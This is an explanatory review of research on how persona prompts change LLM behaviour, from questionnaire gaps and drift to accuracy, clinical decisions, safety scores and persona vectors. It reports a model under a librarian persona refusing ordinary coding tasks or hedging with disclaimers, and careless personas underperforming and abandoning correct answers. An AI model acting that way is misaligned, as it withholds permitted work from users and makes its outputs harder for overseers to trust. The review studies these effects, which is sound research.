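Much of the same team addressed this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the Big Five with questions about the exact behaviour they would measure, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game. They tested 11 models and asked the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table gives the correlation between the answers and the behaviour.

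| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On these tasks, no Big Five trait correlated with behaviour above 0.07, even within one conversation, so Han and colleagues' choice of questionnaire explains part of their result. But the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply when the conversations were separate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use questionnaires as a quick safety test. Overall, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The questions seem to have influenced the behaviour they were meant to predict. Once a model had discussed a policy, such as holding to its own view, it tended to adopt that policy.

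Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 persona descriptions. These made the models' answers about themselves more consistent across conversations, but did not restore the link between those answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it. They warn that companies may get characters that describe themselves differently but behave alike. Their data don't quite establish that, since a low correlation could also mean that the characters behave differently in ways their self-descriptions don't predict.

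Questions written specially for chatbots have not solved the problem either. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about habits such as refusing too often and adding unnecessary disclaimers. The average correlation between their answers and human ratings of their behaviour was 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

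Assigned traits change behaviour when the task fits the trait. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested short scenarios on up to 94 people and kept the 11 in which people's decisions matched their personality scores. In each scenario, the respondent picks a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give away, and explains the choice. GPT-5.4 converts the number and the explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5.

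Yang and colleagues prompted 14 models to be high in a trait (a target score of 4) or low in it (a target of 2). In 12 of the models, behaviour was further from the target than questionnaire answers were, although the difference was very small in two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's questionnaire answers missed the target by 0.31 points on average, and its decisions missed by 0.54. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 0.12 and 0.55.

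A miss of 0.54 can be compared with that of a model that ignores the persona. If such a model always scored 3, it would miss both targets by one point, for an average miss of 1.0. If it always scored 3.5, it would miss by 0.5 and 1.5, which also averages 1.0. All 14 models did better than this, with average misses ranging from 0.32 for the largest Qwen model to 0.92 for one with only 1.7 billion parameters. In most of them, the persona prompt moved behaviour a good part of the way to the target, so a reviewer that calls itself very careful may be only fairly careful.

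This result is much more encouraging than Han and colleagues', and I think the better-matched tasks make it more informative about persona prompts. It may still overstate the change in behaviour, because the score depends partly on the written explanation, and a model can sound generous while giving away an average number of points.

Yang and colleagues reduced the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour by having the model write out its traits, decide which of them the situation involved, and plan how to act before choosing. The gap shrank in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona produced about four-fifths of the reduction. Someone who runs a persona could try the reminder first.

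### When the model or the wording changes

After testing its reviewer, the software team might switch to another model or rewrite the prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the old results would still apply. The researchers tested 57 attributes, from age and religion to risk tolerance and sleep quality, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model and the same model after further training.

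Every prompt contains a short statement about the persona, a situation, and two options, A and B. To isolate one attribute, Zhou and colleagues ask the same question twice and change only that statement. They measure the model's preference in log odds:

z = log P(A) − log P(B).

The persona effect is the difference between the two values of z. In an invented example, option A is starting a business and option B is keeping a secure job. With "You readily take risks", the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20, so z = log(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39. With "You avoid risks", the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, so z = log(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41. The effect of risk tolerance on this question is 1.39 − (−0.41) = 1.8.

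Now suppose that this is the base model, and that after training the effect is 2.7. Training has multiplied it by 1.5. Suppose also that describing the persona as a man instead of a woman had an effect of 0.6 before training and 0.3 afterwards, a multiplier of 0.5. The single multiplier that best fits both attributes is

(1.8 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (1.8² + 0.6²) = 1.4.

It predicts effects of about 2.5 and 0.8. The first is close, but the second is nearly three times too large. Similarly, in OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

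Zhou and colleagues fitted such multipliers on 181 questions and used them to predict persona effects on 45 new ones. On questions left out of the fitting, a single multiplier for each pair removed 64% to 79% of the squared error that came from assuming personas had no effect. Giving each attribute and question type its own multiplier helped only a little more. The gain was largest in OLMo-3, at 3.1 percentage points, and of the other six pairs only Qwen2.5 clearly improved.

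So a persona effect can follow a pattern that holds for new questions, but the pattern mostly failed to carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues applied the detailed multipliers from each pair to each of the others, in 42 combinations, adjusting the overall strength to suit the new model. In 40 of the 42, the transferred pattern predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model, and in 29 the loss was statistically significant. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses, but then the transferred pattern added almost nothing.

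Two patterns can be nearly identical and still fail in this way. Suppose training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 and that of gender by 0.9 in one model, and does the reverse in another. The two lists have a similarity score of 0.98 because all the numbers are close to 1. But a list adds only the small differences between attributes to what a single multiplier provides, and those differences are reversed in the second model. If the original effects are equal in size, applying the first model's list to the second gives about four times the squared error of a single multiplier.

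Rewording caused similar trouble within a single model. When one new template described the persona in the third person and presented the text as a respondent's profile, multipliers fitted to the new wording worked better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Other changes did less harm. When only the sample questions in the prompt changed, the old pattern was still useful in four of the six pairs. A builder who switches models or rewrites a persona should therefore test the persona again, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

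The length of a profile may matter even more. Zhou and colleagues inserted single trait statements into full DeepPersona profiles. In base models, a trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. The other details may have outweighed it, or it may have had less effect because it was one line in a very long prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If chat models behave similarly, the reviewer's bluntness could have little effect in a profile that also describes the fishing town and the boat engines.

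All of these results come from small models that chose between two letters. Persona effects may carry over more reliably in larger models, and open-ended writing may give different results.

### Staying in character over a long conversation

In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

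Newer studies have found similar results. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhandari and others in which characters drifted back towards neutral behaviour during long discussions. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and others (2026) found that models talking to one another slide towards a generic helpful voice. If a company gives its assistant a strong personality, the assistant will probably become blander as the conversation goes on.

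Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy result is one possible explanation. A few questionnaire answers earlier in the conversation changed what the models did next, and a long conversation contains far more text. The same mechanism could also strengthen a character if its earlier replies are vivid enough to serve as examples.

There is less evidence on drift than on questionnaires. Han, Yang, Zhou and their colleagues all used short exchanges, so they measured characters soon after the model had read the description. A companion app may keep a character going for months.

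### Differing from other characters as people differ

Social scientists who simulate survey respondents need them to vary as real people do. Xiao and colleagues call the failure to vary this way persona collapse. They built 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models answer the Big Five Inventory as each persona. They compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans.

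The researchers treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured the shape of the cloud of points. *Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them. *Complexity* estimates the number of independent ways in which respondents differ from those most like them. They also measured, in standard deviations, the gap between personas described as high in a trait and those described as low in it.

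| Respondents | Coverage | Complexity | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the human pattern. CoSER-Llama, fine-tuned on literary characters, answered "3" to 84% of the questions. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, produced plenty of variety, but hardly any of it resembled real people. As the number of personas rose from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed far below the human level.

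The models that followed their descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated them most. Whenever the ranking of personas closely matched the assigned levels, the gap between high and low was more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, where a gap of two counts as huge. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they assigned the personas to opposite ends of the trait they were measuring. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about four on the same measure, so a gap of 13.7 is still a gross exaggeration.

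Results differed by task. CoSER-Llama had the least varied personalities but gave the widest range of answers to 131 moral questions. Those answers had little to do with the assigned personas. In every model, a persona's political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation. When the personas introduced themselves, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their social class only 23%, so a simulated town could look diverse while showing little sign of class.

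Most of these models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the largest systems may do better. But within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model exaggerated traits far more than the smallest one.

Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness when they compared their small models with real American survey data. For each pair of social groups, they checked whether the model correctly identified which group was more likely to give a particular answer. The models were right 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on which group was more likely 95% of the time.

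## What else changes when a model is given a persona?

A persona prompt can unintentionally change how often the model gets facts right, whether it finishes a task, and how it answers moral questions. The software team wants its reviewer to be blunt and careful, but most of all to find bugs.

### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

People often assign a persona in the hope of getting better answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide to ChatGPT from June 2023 that included the formula "Act as a" followed by a role. In human writing, experts get more facts right than other people do, so describing an expert ought to make correct text more likely from a base model, which might otherwise continue a question in anybody's voice. A chat model already answers as a well-informed assistant, so an expert persona probably helps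 it less.

Early research also made the advice look better supported than it was. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the exact one. Some never tested the model without a persona. In one, the researchers had a stronger model process the persona's answers, which could have improved the results by itself.

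Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared models' accuracy with and without a persona. They gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional subjects, under 162 personas such as lawyer, mother and software engineer. None of the personas significantly improved accuracy, and some reduced it. Personas that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other personas, but no better than using no persona.

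Zheng and colleagues found that picking the best persona for each question would raise accuracy significantly, but the automatic ways of picking it that they tried often did no better than choosing at random. Luck can explain much of this, so the result probably isn't good news for personas. Suppose that a model gets a hard question wrong, and that each of 162 personas has an independent 5% chance of changing its answer to the right one. The probability that at least one persona succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶², which is more than 99.9%, but nobody could know beforehand which one it would be.

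*Principled Personas* tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. With an expert persona, accuracy rose or showed no significant change in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The gains were small. Making the expert one step more specialised, for example from mathematics to abstract algebra, added about 0.8 percentage points on average, and bringing the expertise one step closer to the subject of the question added 0.2. One model, Gemma 2 27B, lost accuracy on 22% of the tasks when it played the most specialised experts and gained accuracy on half as many.

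Details irrelevant to the task did more harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. The worst name or colour for a task lowered some scores by almost 30 percentage points. A typical one did much less harm, but names and colours still lowered accuracy significantly on average, and larger models were no more robust than small ones.

The researchers tried telling the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its work. They also tried having it answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. Both remedies protected accuracy in the two largest models but tended to make smaller ones worse.

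The reviewer's fishing town and boat engines are about as irrelevant to code as a favourite colour. But each persona in the study had only one attribute, so the results don't show whether a page of such details does more harm than one or whether their effects mostly cancel out.

The length of a persona seems to matter. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared short and long versions of the same expert personas. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. On open-ended tasks, which a model marked out of 10, the long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding.

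In one example, Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only one of the 36 outcomes is too low. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 and said that nine outcomes give less than 3. The researchers suggest, only as a possibility, that a persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. That would explain why tone and format improve while accuracy falls.

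Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. These models did better at reasoning, coding and science when given any persona, whatever its field, so the expertise in the description is unlikely to have been the cause. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra text, which may have prompted longer reasoning.

Expert personas can also make answers deeper but less clear. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria. With the best method of choosing a role, the average score hardly changed, from 4.39 to 4.38, but depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Roles slightly improved answers to requests for advice, especially about medicine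 or psychology, and made explanations of concepts worse.

The gain in depth may be partly superficial. The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, the answers grew longer, and models that judge text tend to score longer answers higher. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model by now. Still, the result suggests that an expert persona is useful for getting an answer in an expert's manner, though it is a poor way to get more correct answers.

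### The librarian who would not write code

Newer models have been harder to improve this way because they already do so well. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave 12 programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model did every task five times without a persona and five times as each of three characters: Maya, a thorough senior engineer; Ron, a start-up engineer who likes things minimal; and Linnea, a research librarian. Each character had a biography of several paragraphs that contained no instructions on how to write code, and Linnea's didn't mention code at all.

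The table gives the average share of automated tests that the code passed.

| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea, librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Neither engineer persona improved the code, though with scores this high there was little room to. The surprising result came from Linnea, a persona Salomon and colleagues had included only to check whether a long prompt has an effect by itself. In 55 of its 60 replies as Linnea, Opus added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer". In 12 of them it wrote no code. Given the same biography, GPT-5.5 wrote the code and added no disclaimers.

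Refusals explain roughly three quarters of the fall, because a reply without code scored zero. If the other 48 replies had averaged the usual 0.92, the overall average would have been 48/60 × 0.92 = 0.74. It was actually 0.67, so those 48 replies averaged about 0.84. The rest of the fall came from replies that contained code but passed fewer tests.

Opus was playing the character well. A research librarian asked to repair a TypeScript module might well say that it isn't her field. Following the description closely counted as success in the previous section, but here it made the model worse at its job. The person who wrote the prompt never asked for a character that declines work, and would have seen no warning of it in the biography.

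The evidence has limits. Salomon and colleagues registered their main analysis beforehand, but they counted the disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them. They tested only one character from outside engineering. When they reanalysed the data allowing the effect to vary between tasks, the difference in correctness between the two models was no longer statistically significant. But the disclaimers are hard to dismiss, since they appeared in most of Opus's replies on all 12 tasks.

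A persona with the right profession could cause a milder version of the same problem. The invented reviewer is an expert in database security, according to her character sheet. A model that follows characters closely might therefore hedge about a fault in the user interface, and the team could mistake the hedging for a lack of ability.

### Decisions about surgery and money

Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, studied decisions with no agreed right answer. They built a simulated spine surgery department of seven agents, which discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck presses on the spinal cord. A chair then decided what to do in each case. The agents wrote their reports on each patient once, and the researchers reused those reports unchanged in every run, varying only the prompts for the chair and its deputy.

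The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. Bai and colleagues wrote each persona in two ways, as rules of conduct and as personality traits alone. The table shows how often the chair decided to operate immediately.

| Chair | Persona written as rules | Persona written as traits |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 78% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

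Without a persona, the figure was 57%. The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. Even the avoidant chair with rules intended surgery in 88% of its decisions, but it ordered an average of 5.1 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the chair without a persona and 0.7 for the autocratic one.

The results for the rules are less surprising than they look, because the rules came close to telling the autocratic chair to operate. They told it to decide quickly and brush aside objections, and gave the example that conservative treatment would only waste time. The trait descriptions are a better test of side effects because they did not mention treatment, tests or families. They kept 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on operating at once and 76% of the avoidant persona's.

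Other behaviour appeared only when the prompt included the rules. The autocratic chair left 72% of the neurologist's warnings unaddressed under the rules, but 50% with traits alone, the same as the chair without a persona. The avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs when the rules told it to, but in only 8% with traits alone. So the trait descriptions changed how quickly the chair committed itself and how much it checked, but mostly did not make it neglect a doctor's duties. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have kept it from doing so.

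The autocratic and avoidant personas also made the department look more reliable. Without a persona, three runs on the same patient reached the same decision in 50% of cases. With the autocratic rules they agreed in 85% of cases, and with the avoidant rules in 90%. But a chair that nearly always gives the same answer will agree with itself whatever the evidence. If it chooses option i with probability pᵢ for every patient, the chance that three runs agree is

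Σ pᵢ³.

The autocratic chair operated in 93.3% of runs and ordered tests first in the other 6.7%, so three runs would all agree 81% of the time by chance (0.933³ + 0.067³ = 0.81). The actual rate was only slightly higher, at 85%. For the chair without a persona, chance would give only 25%, half the actual rate. A company that used agreement between runs to choose a persona might pick the one whose decisions depended least on the patient.

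In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his records showed signs of both pressure on the spinal cord and a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse, and a year later they treated the fluid with a shunt. The case shows that a consistent decision can leave out something important, though it doesn't prove that the operation was wrong, since the real doctors chose it too.

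Personas had a less dramatic effect in a study of cooperation. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas on four small open models, which played a money game in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, both players chose to split or steal. If both split, each received 3 points, and if both stole, each received 1. If only one stole, it received 5 and the other got nothing.

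Both players split in about 74% of 2,400 rounds, even though several of the characters were selfish, cynical or vengeful. Phi-4 and the smallest model, Ministral 3B, almost always cooperated, while two Gemma models varied more. Generous and dutiful characters were the most cooperative. The characters most likely to exploit the other player were those the researchers called analytical, but there were only two of them, a detached young woman and a man who loves risk. The man was described as preferring high rewards to safety, which is almost advice to steal. This is too little evidence to conclude that an analytical persona makes a model greedy.

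### Safety and bias

Some side effects of personas involve behaviour that developers deliberately trained into the model. Fitz and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models with strings of adjectives such as "extremely messy" and "extremely careless", a method developed by Serapio-García and colleagues. The models then took several standard tests in character, including TruthfulQA for whether a model repeats common false beliefs, ETHICS for moral judgement, and MMLU for general ability.

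The clearest results are below, in percentage points relative to the same model without a persona.

| Persona | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very conscientious | ETHICS, questions about duty | GPT-4.1 +3.5, Llama 3 70B +6.9 |
| Very extraverted | TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 −4.6, Llama 4 −6.8, Llama 3 −9.4 |
| Very neurotic | ETHICS, everyday morality | Llama 3 70B −10.5 |
| Neither high nor low in agreeableness | TruthfulQA | Llama 4 +9.2 |
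| Disagreeable, careless and neurotic | ETHICS, everyday morality | GPT-4.1 −26.4, Llama 3 70B −22.0 |
| Neither high nor low in any trait | TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 +3.9 |

High neuroticism affected GPT-4.1 much less than it affected the Llama models. Fitz and colleagues don't highlight a single figure for openness, but the default persona they recommend includes high openness and high conscientiousness.

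The extraversion result is the most relevant to ordinary products, because many companies want a lively, outgoing assistant and few would deploy an "extremely careless" one. If the result holds for newer models, an outgoing assistant may repeat popular myths more often than a quieter one. The adjectives were as strong as the method allows, so a mildly cheerful persona would probably have a smaller effect.

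Low conscientiousness had the largest effect of any single trait, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Fitz and colleagues write that it lowered models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points. Their averages over several wordings of the prompt show smaller gaps, even though these compare low conscientiousness with high. The gaps were 13.5 points on TruthfulQA, 14.3 on everyday morality and about 5 on questions about duty. For MMLU, the table of averages gives scores of 86% and 82%, but a worked example in the same appendix uses 85% and 70%. The combined persona included low conscientiousness, which supposedly damages general ability, yet it lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points.

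When the researchers told the model that its answer to a question was wrong, highly conscientious personas changed their answer 29% of the time, and careless ones 76% of the time. For a code reviewer, this could matter more than a few points on a knowledge test, because programmers often argue with their reviewers.

These scores don't show that the model has lost its knowledge or its values, though the user gets a wrong answer whether or not it has. A model that plays an extremely careless character should give some careless answers, just as a model that plays Darwin should deny knowing about DNA. Fitz and colleagues mention this possibility when they describe the low scores as a kind of underperformance.

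Their questionnaire results also suggest a risk in using a Big Five prompt for the blunt reviewer, because it would probably turn bluntness into low agreeableness. At the lowest level of that trait, GPT-4.1's score on a psychopathy questionnaire rose from 1.33 to about 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. The adjectives for that level include "immoral", so the jump may only reflect the prompt's wording. Even so, the result is a good reason to write "says plainly what is wrong with the code" instead of assigning a low level of a broad trait.

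A persona can also make a model more cautious. In Hu and colleagues' tests, giving models a long description of a safety monitor raised their refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers, from 53.2% to 70.9%. People have also used personas to make models less likely to refuse.

In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues reported in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* that a persona in the system prompt could change how toxic the model's output was. Gupta and colleagues found that personas could also bring out implicit biases in a model's reasoning. Both results helped make personas a safety topic, but they come from early chat models, and researchers have since mostly studied other questions. Fitz and colleagues, for instance, did not measure toxic language.

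Zheng and colleagues checked newer models for one kind of bias. They compared matched family and social roles, such as father and mother, and found that models answered more accurately in neutral roles than in gendered ones. Models also did slightly better in masculine roles than in feminine ones, but the differences were small. Across 65 occupations, the share of men in a job did not predict how accurately the model answered in that role. These results are mildly reassuring about factual questions, but they do not show whether a persona changes how a model talks about men and women.

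### Is it the character or the wording?

Models react to small changes in any prompt, so some apparent effects of a persona may come from its wording rather than the character. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested this by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For all seven models and all five sets of questions, answers varied more between the personas than between the paraphrases, so rewording alone doesn't explain the differences. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases all meant nearly the same thing and probably resembled one another more than the personas did.

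Two of the larger effects also persisted when the researchers changed the wording. Fitz and colleagues averaged their conscientiousness results over prompts in academic, poetic and childlike styles, with the adjectives in different orders. Bai and colleagues rewrote the rules for their chairs and got similar results on ten of the cases.

Sometimes a single sentence in the biography could explain the effect. As Ron, the minimalist engineer, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote replies that were 30% shorter, and GPT-5.5's were 25% shorter. But Ron's biography included a sentence saying that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have just followed that sentence, and they did not test the biography without it. Linnea's refusals can't be explained this way, because her biography contained nothing about declining work.

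A persona's effects also depend on the model more in some studies than in others. Zheng and colleagues found that two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, showed no significant change in accuracy under any of the 162 personas. In the clinical study, by contrast, replacing the model that played the chair and deputy changed each chair's rate of operating immediately by only 3 to 20 points, much less than the gap between the autocratic and avoidant personas.

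The average effects are small, but that is only limited reassurance about any particular persona. Most of the 162 personas had nothing to do with answering multiple-choice questions. The largest changes came from personas whose descriptions implied something about the task, such as a librarian asked for help with programming or an anxious surgeon deciding whether to operate. A persona that has no effect on a general knowledge test could therefore still cause problems in the job it was written for.

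## What happens inside the model when it takes on a persona?

Behavioural tests can reveal a persona's side effects only in the tasks that researchers think to try. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers the network computes while it reads a persona prompt and answers in character. Some patterns in those numbers correlate with particular traits, and a few appear before the model starts its answer.

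### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and passes an updated list to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, each list has 3,584 numbers.

A single activation rarely means much alone, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns that raise some activations and lower others in fixed proportions. If a direction corresponds to politeness, the text tends to be more polite the further the activations lie along it. Networks seem to store many concepts this way, including character traits, though they probably store some information in other ways.

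### Deriving a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using it on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works:

1. Write prompts that ask for the trait and prompts that ask for its opposite.
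2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Have a second model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and throw out the failures.
4. Take the activations at one layer and average them, first over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers of each kind.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, with h₊ for the average under the trait and h₋ for the average under its opposite,

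v = h₊ − h₋.

Suppose a network has only two numbers per token. Two answers written under blunt prompts have activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two written under tactful prompts have (1, 5) and (3, 7), which average (2, 6). The vector for bluntness is the difference between the averages, (5, 2) − (2, 6) = (3, −4), so the first number is higher in blunt answers than in tactful ones, and the second is lower.

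The vector can then score a new persona prompt. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, take the activations a at the prompt's last token and project them onto the vector:

s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖.

Here a · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the vector's length, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. A prompt with activations of (4, 2) scores (4 × 3 − 2 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.8. That score means little by itself, but on the same scale the average blunt answer scores 1.4 and the average tactful one −3.6, so the prompt is on the blunt side.

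Researchers can also add some of the vector to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. Adding half of (3, −4) turns (4, 2) into (5.5, 0). If the answers then become blunter, the direction affects behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Chen and colleagues' vectors passed this test, according to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*

A model usually writes the contrasting prompts. Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of prompts for each trait and 40 questions to go with them, so their vectors measure each trait as Haiku described it, which may differ from what the user means. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an automatic process turned the trait "consistent" into instructions to prefer traditional methods and avoid innovative ideas. This fits the Big Five, where low openness is often labelled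 "consistent", but a user who wanted a character that keeps its promises would be measuring a different trait.

Small changes in wording do less damage. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) paraphrased the contrasting prompts for seven traits and derived the vectors again. The new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They ranked cases in much the same order as the originals did, but the scores shifted, so anyone using a fixed alarm threshold would need to reset it.

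### Scoring a prompt before the model answers

To check their scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels, and ran them through Llama 3.2 3B. The correlation between the requested level and the score was about 0.85 to 0.95 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity. It was about 0.75 for encouragement and sycophancy, and 0.58 for hallucination.

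These are good results for a method that needs no answer from the model, but they show only that the score follows what the prompt requests. A prompt requesting a sycophant should score high for sycophancy even if the model then argues with the user. Questionnaires have the same weakness. Haiku also wrote both the prompts used to build the vectors and the prompts used to test them, so the scores may partly reflect the words it tends to use. The researchers also picked the layer that gave the best fit on these same test prompts.

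Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The software team therefore could not use these scores to fairly compare its reviewer's full profile with the three sentences the profile started from.

Karny and colleagues then had 80 people design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. The predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Seeing the scores made people trust their chatbots more, but did not make them revise their prompts more often. That is slightly worrying, because the tool is least reliable on hallucination.

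### Traits that come together

Traits are related to one another inside the model. Geng and colleagues started from millions of ratings that volunteers had given to 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. In these ratings, two traits are close if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. They then derived vectors for 385 of the scales in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how closely the vectors aligned with one another. The relations between traits in the model had a correlation of 0.77 with those in the human ratings. The model's two main axes resembled warmth and competence, which psychologists had long ago found in people's impressions of each other.

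To get clear examples of unpleasant traits, the prompts paired traits with characters, such as "cunning" with Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. The match might have come from what the model had read about famous characters. But when the researchers left the names out, the correlation across the same 220 traits fell only from 0.78 to 0.64.

Overlapping directions could plausibly explain why one trait word in a prompt also brings out related traits. If people tend to see blunt characters as cold, the model's directions for bluntness and coldness probably overlap.

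Traits can also interfere with each other. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits. The model expressed both traits in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both became much weaker than they had been alone in the other 40. All 40 consisted of two traits that the model does not show by default. Similarly, Serapio-García and colleagues got less of each trait when they set all five to extremes, although strong steering is a cruder intervention than a prompt.

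### The Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped whole characters in the same way for *The Assistant Axis*, using the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and Claude wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. They kept the answers in which the model took on the role and averaged the model's activations over them.

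In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost to sober professionals such as the consultant and the reviewer. The order of the roles was very similar across the models (correlations above 0.92). On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant persona was 0.03 from the professional end. It was much nearer the middle on each of the next nine directions.

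The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation in its default persona minus its average activation across all the roles it fully played. Steering along this axis changes how completely the model takes on a character. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and then asked for its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and prayed to the god of the code.

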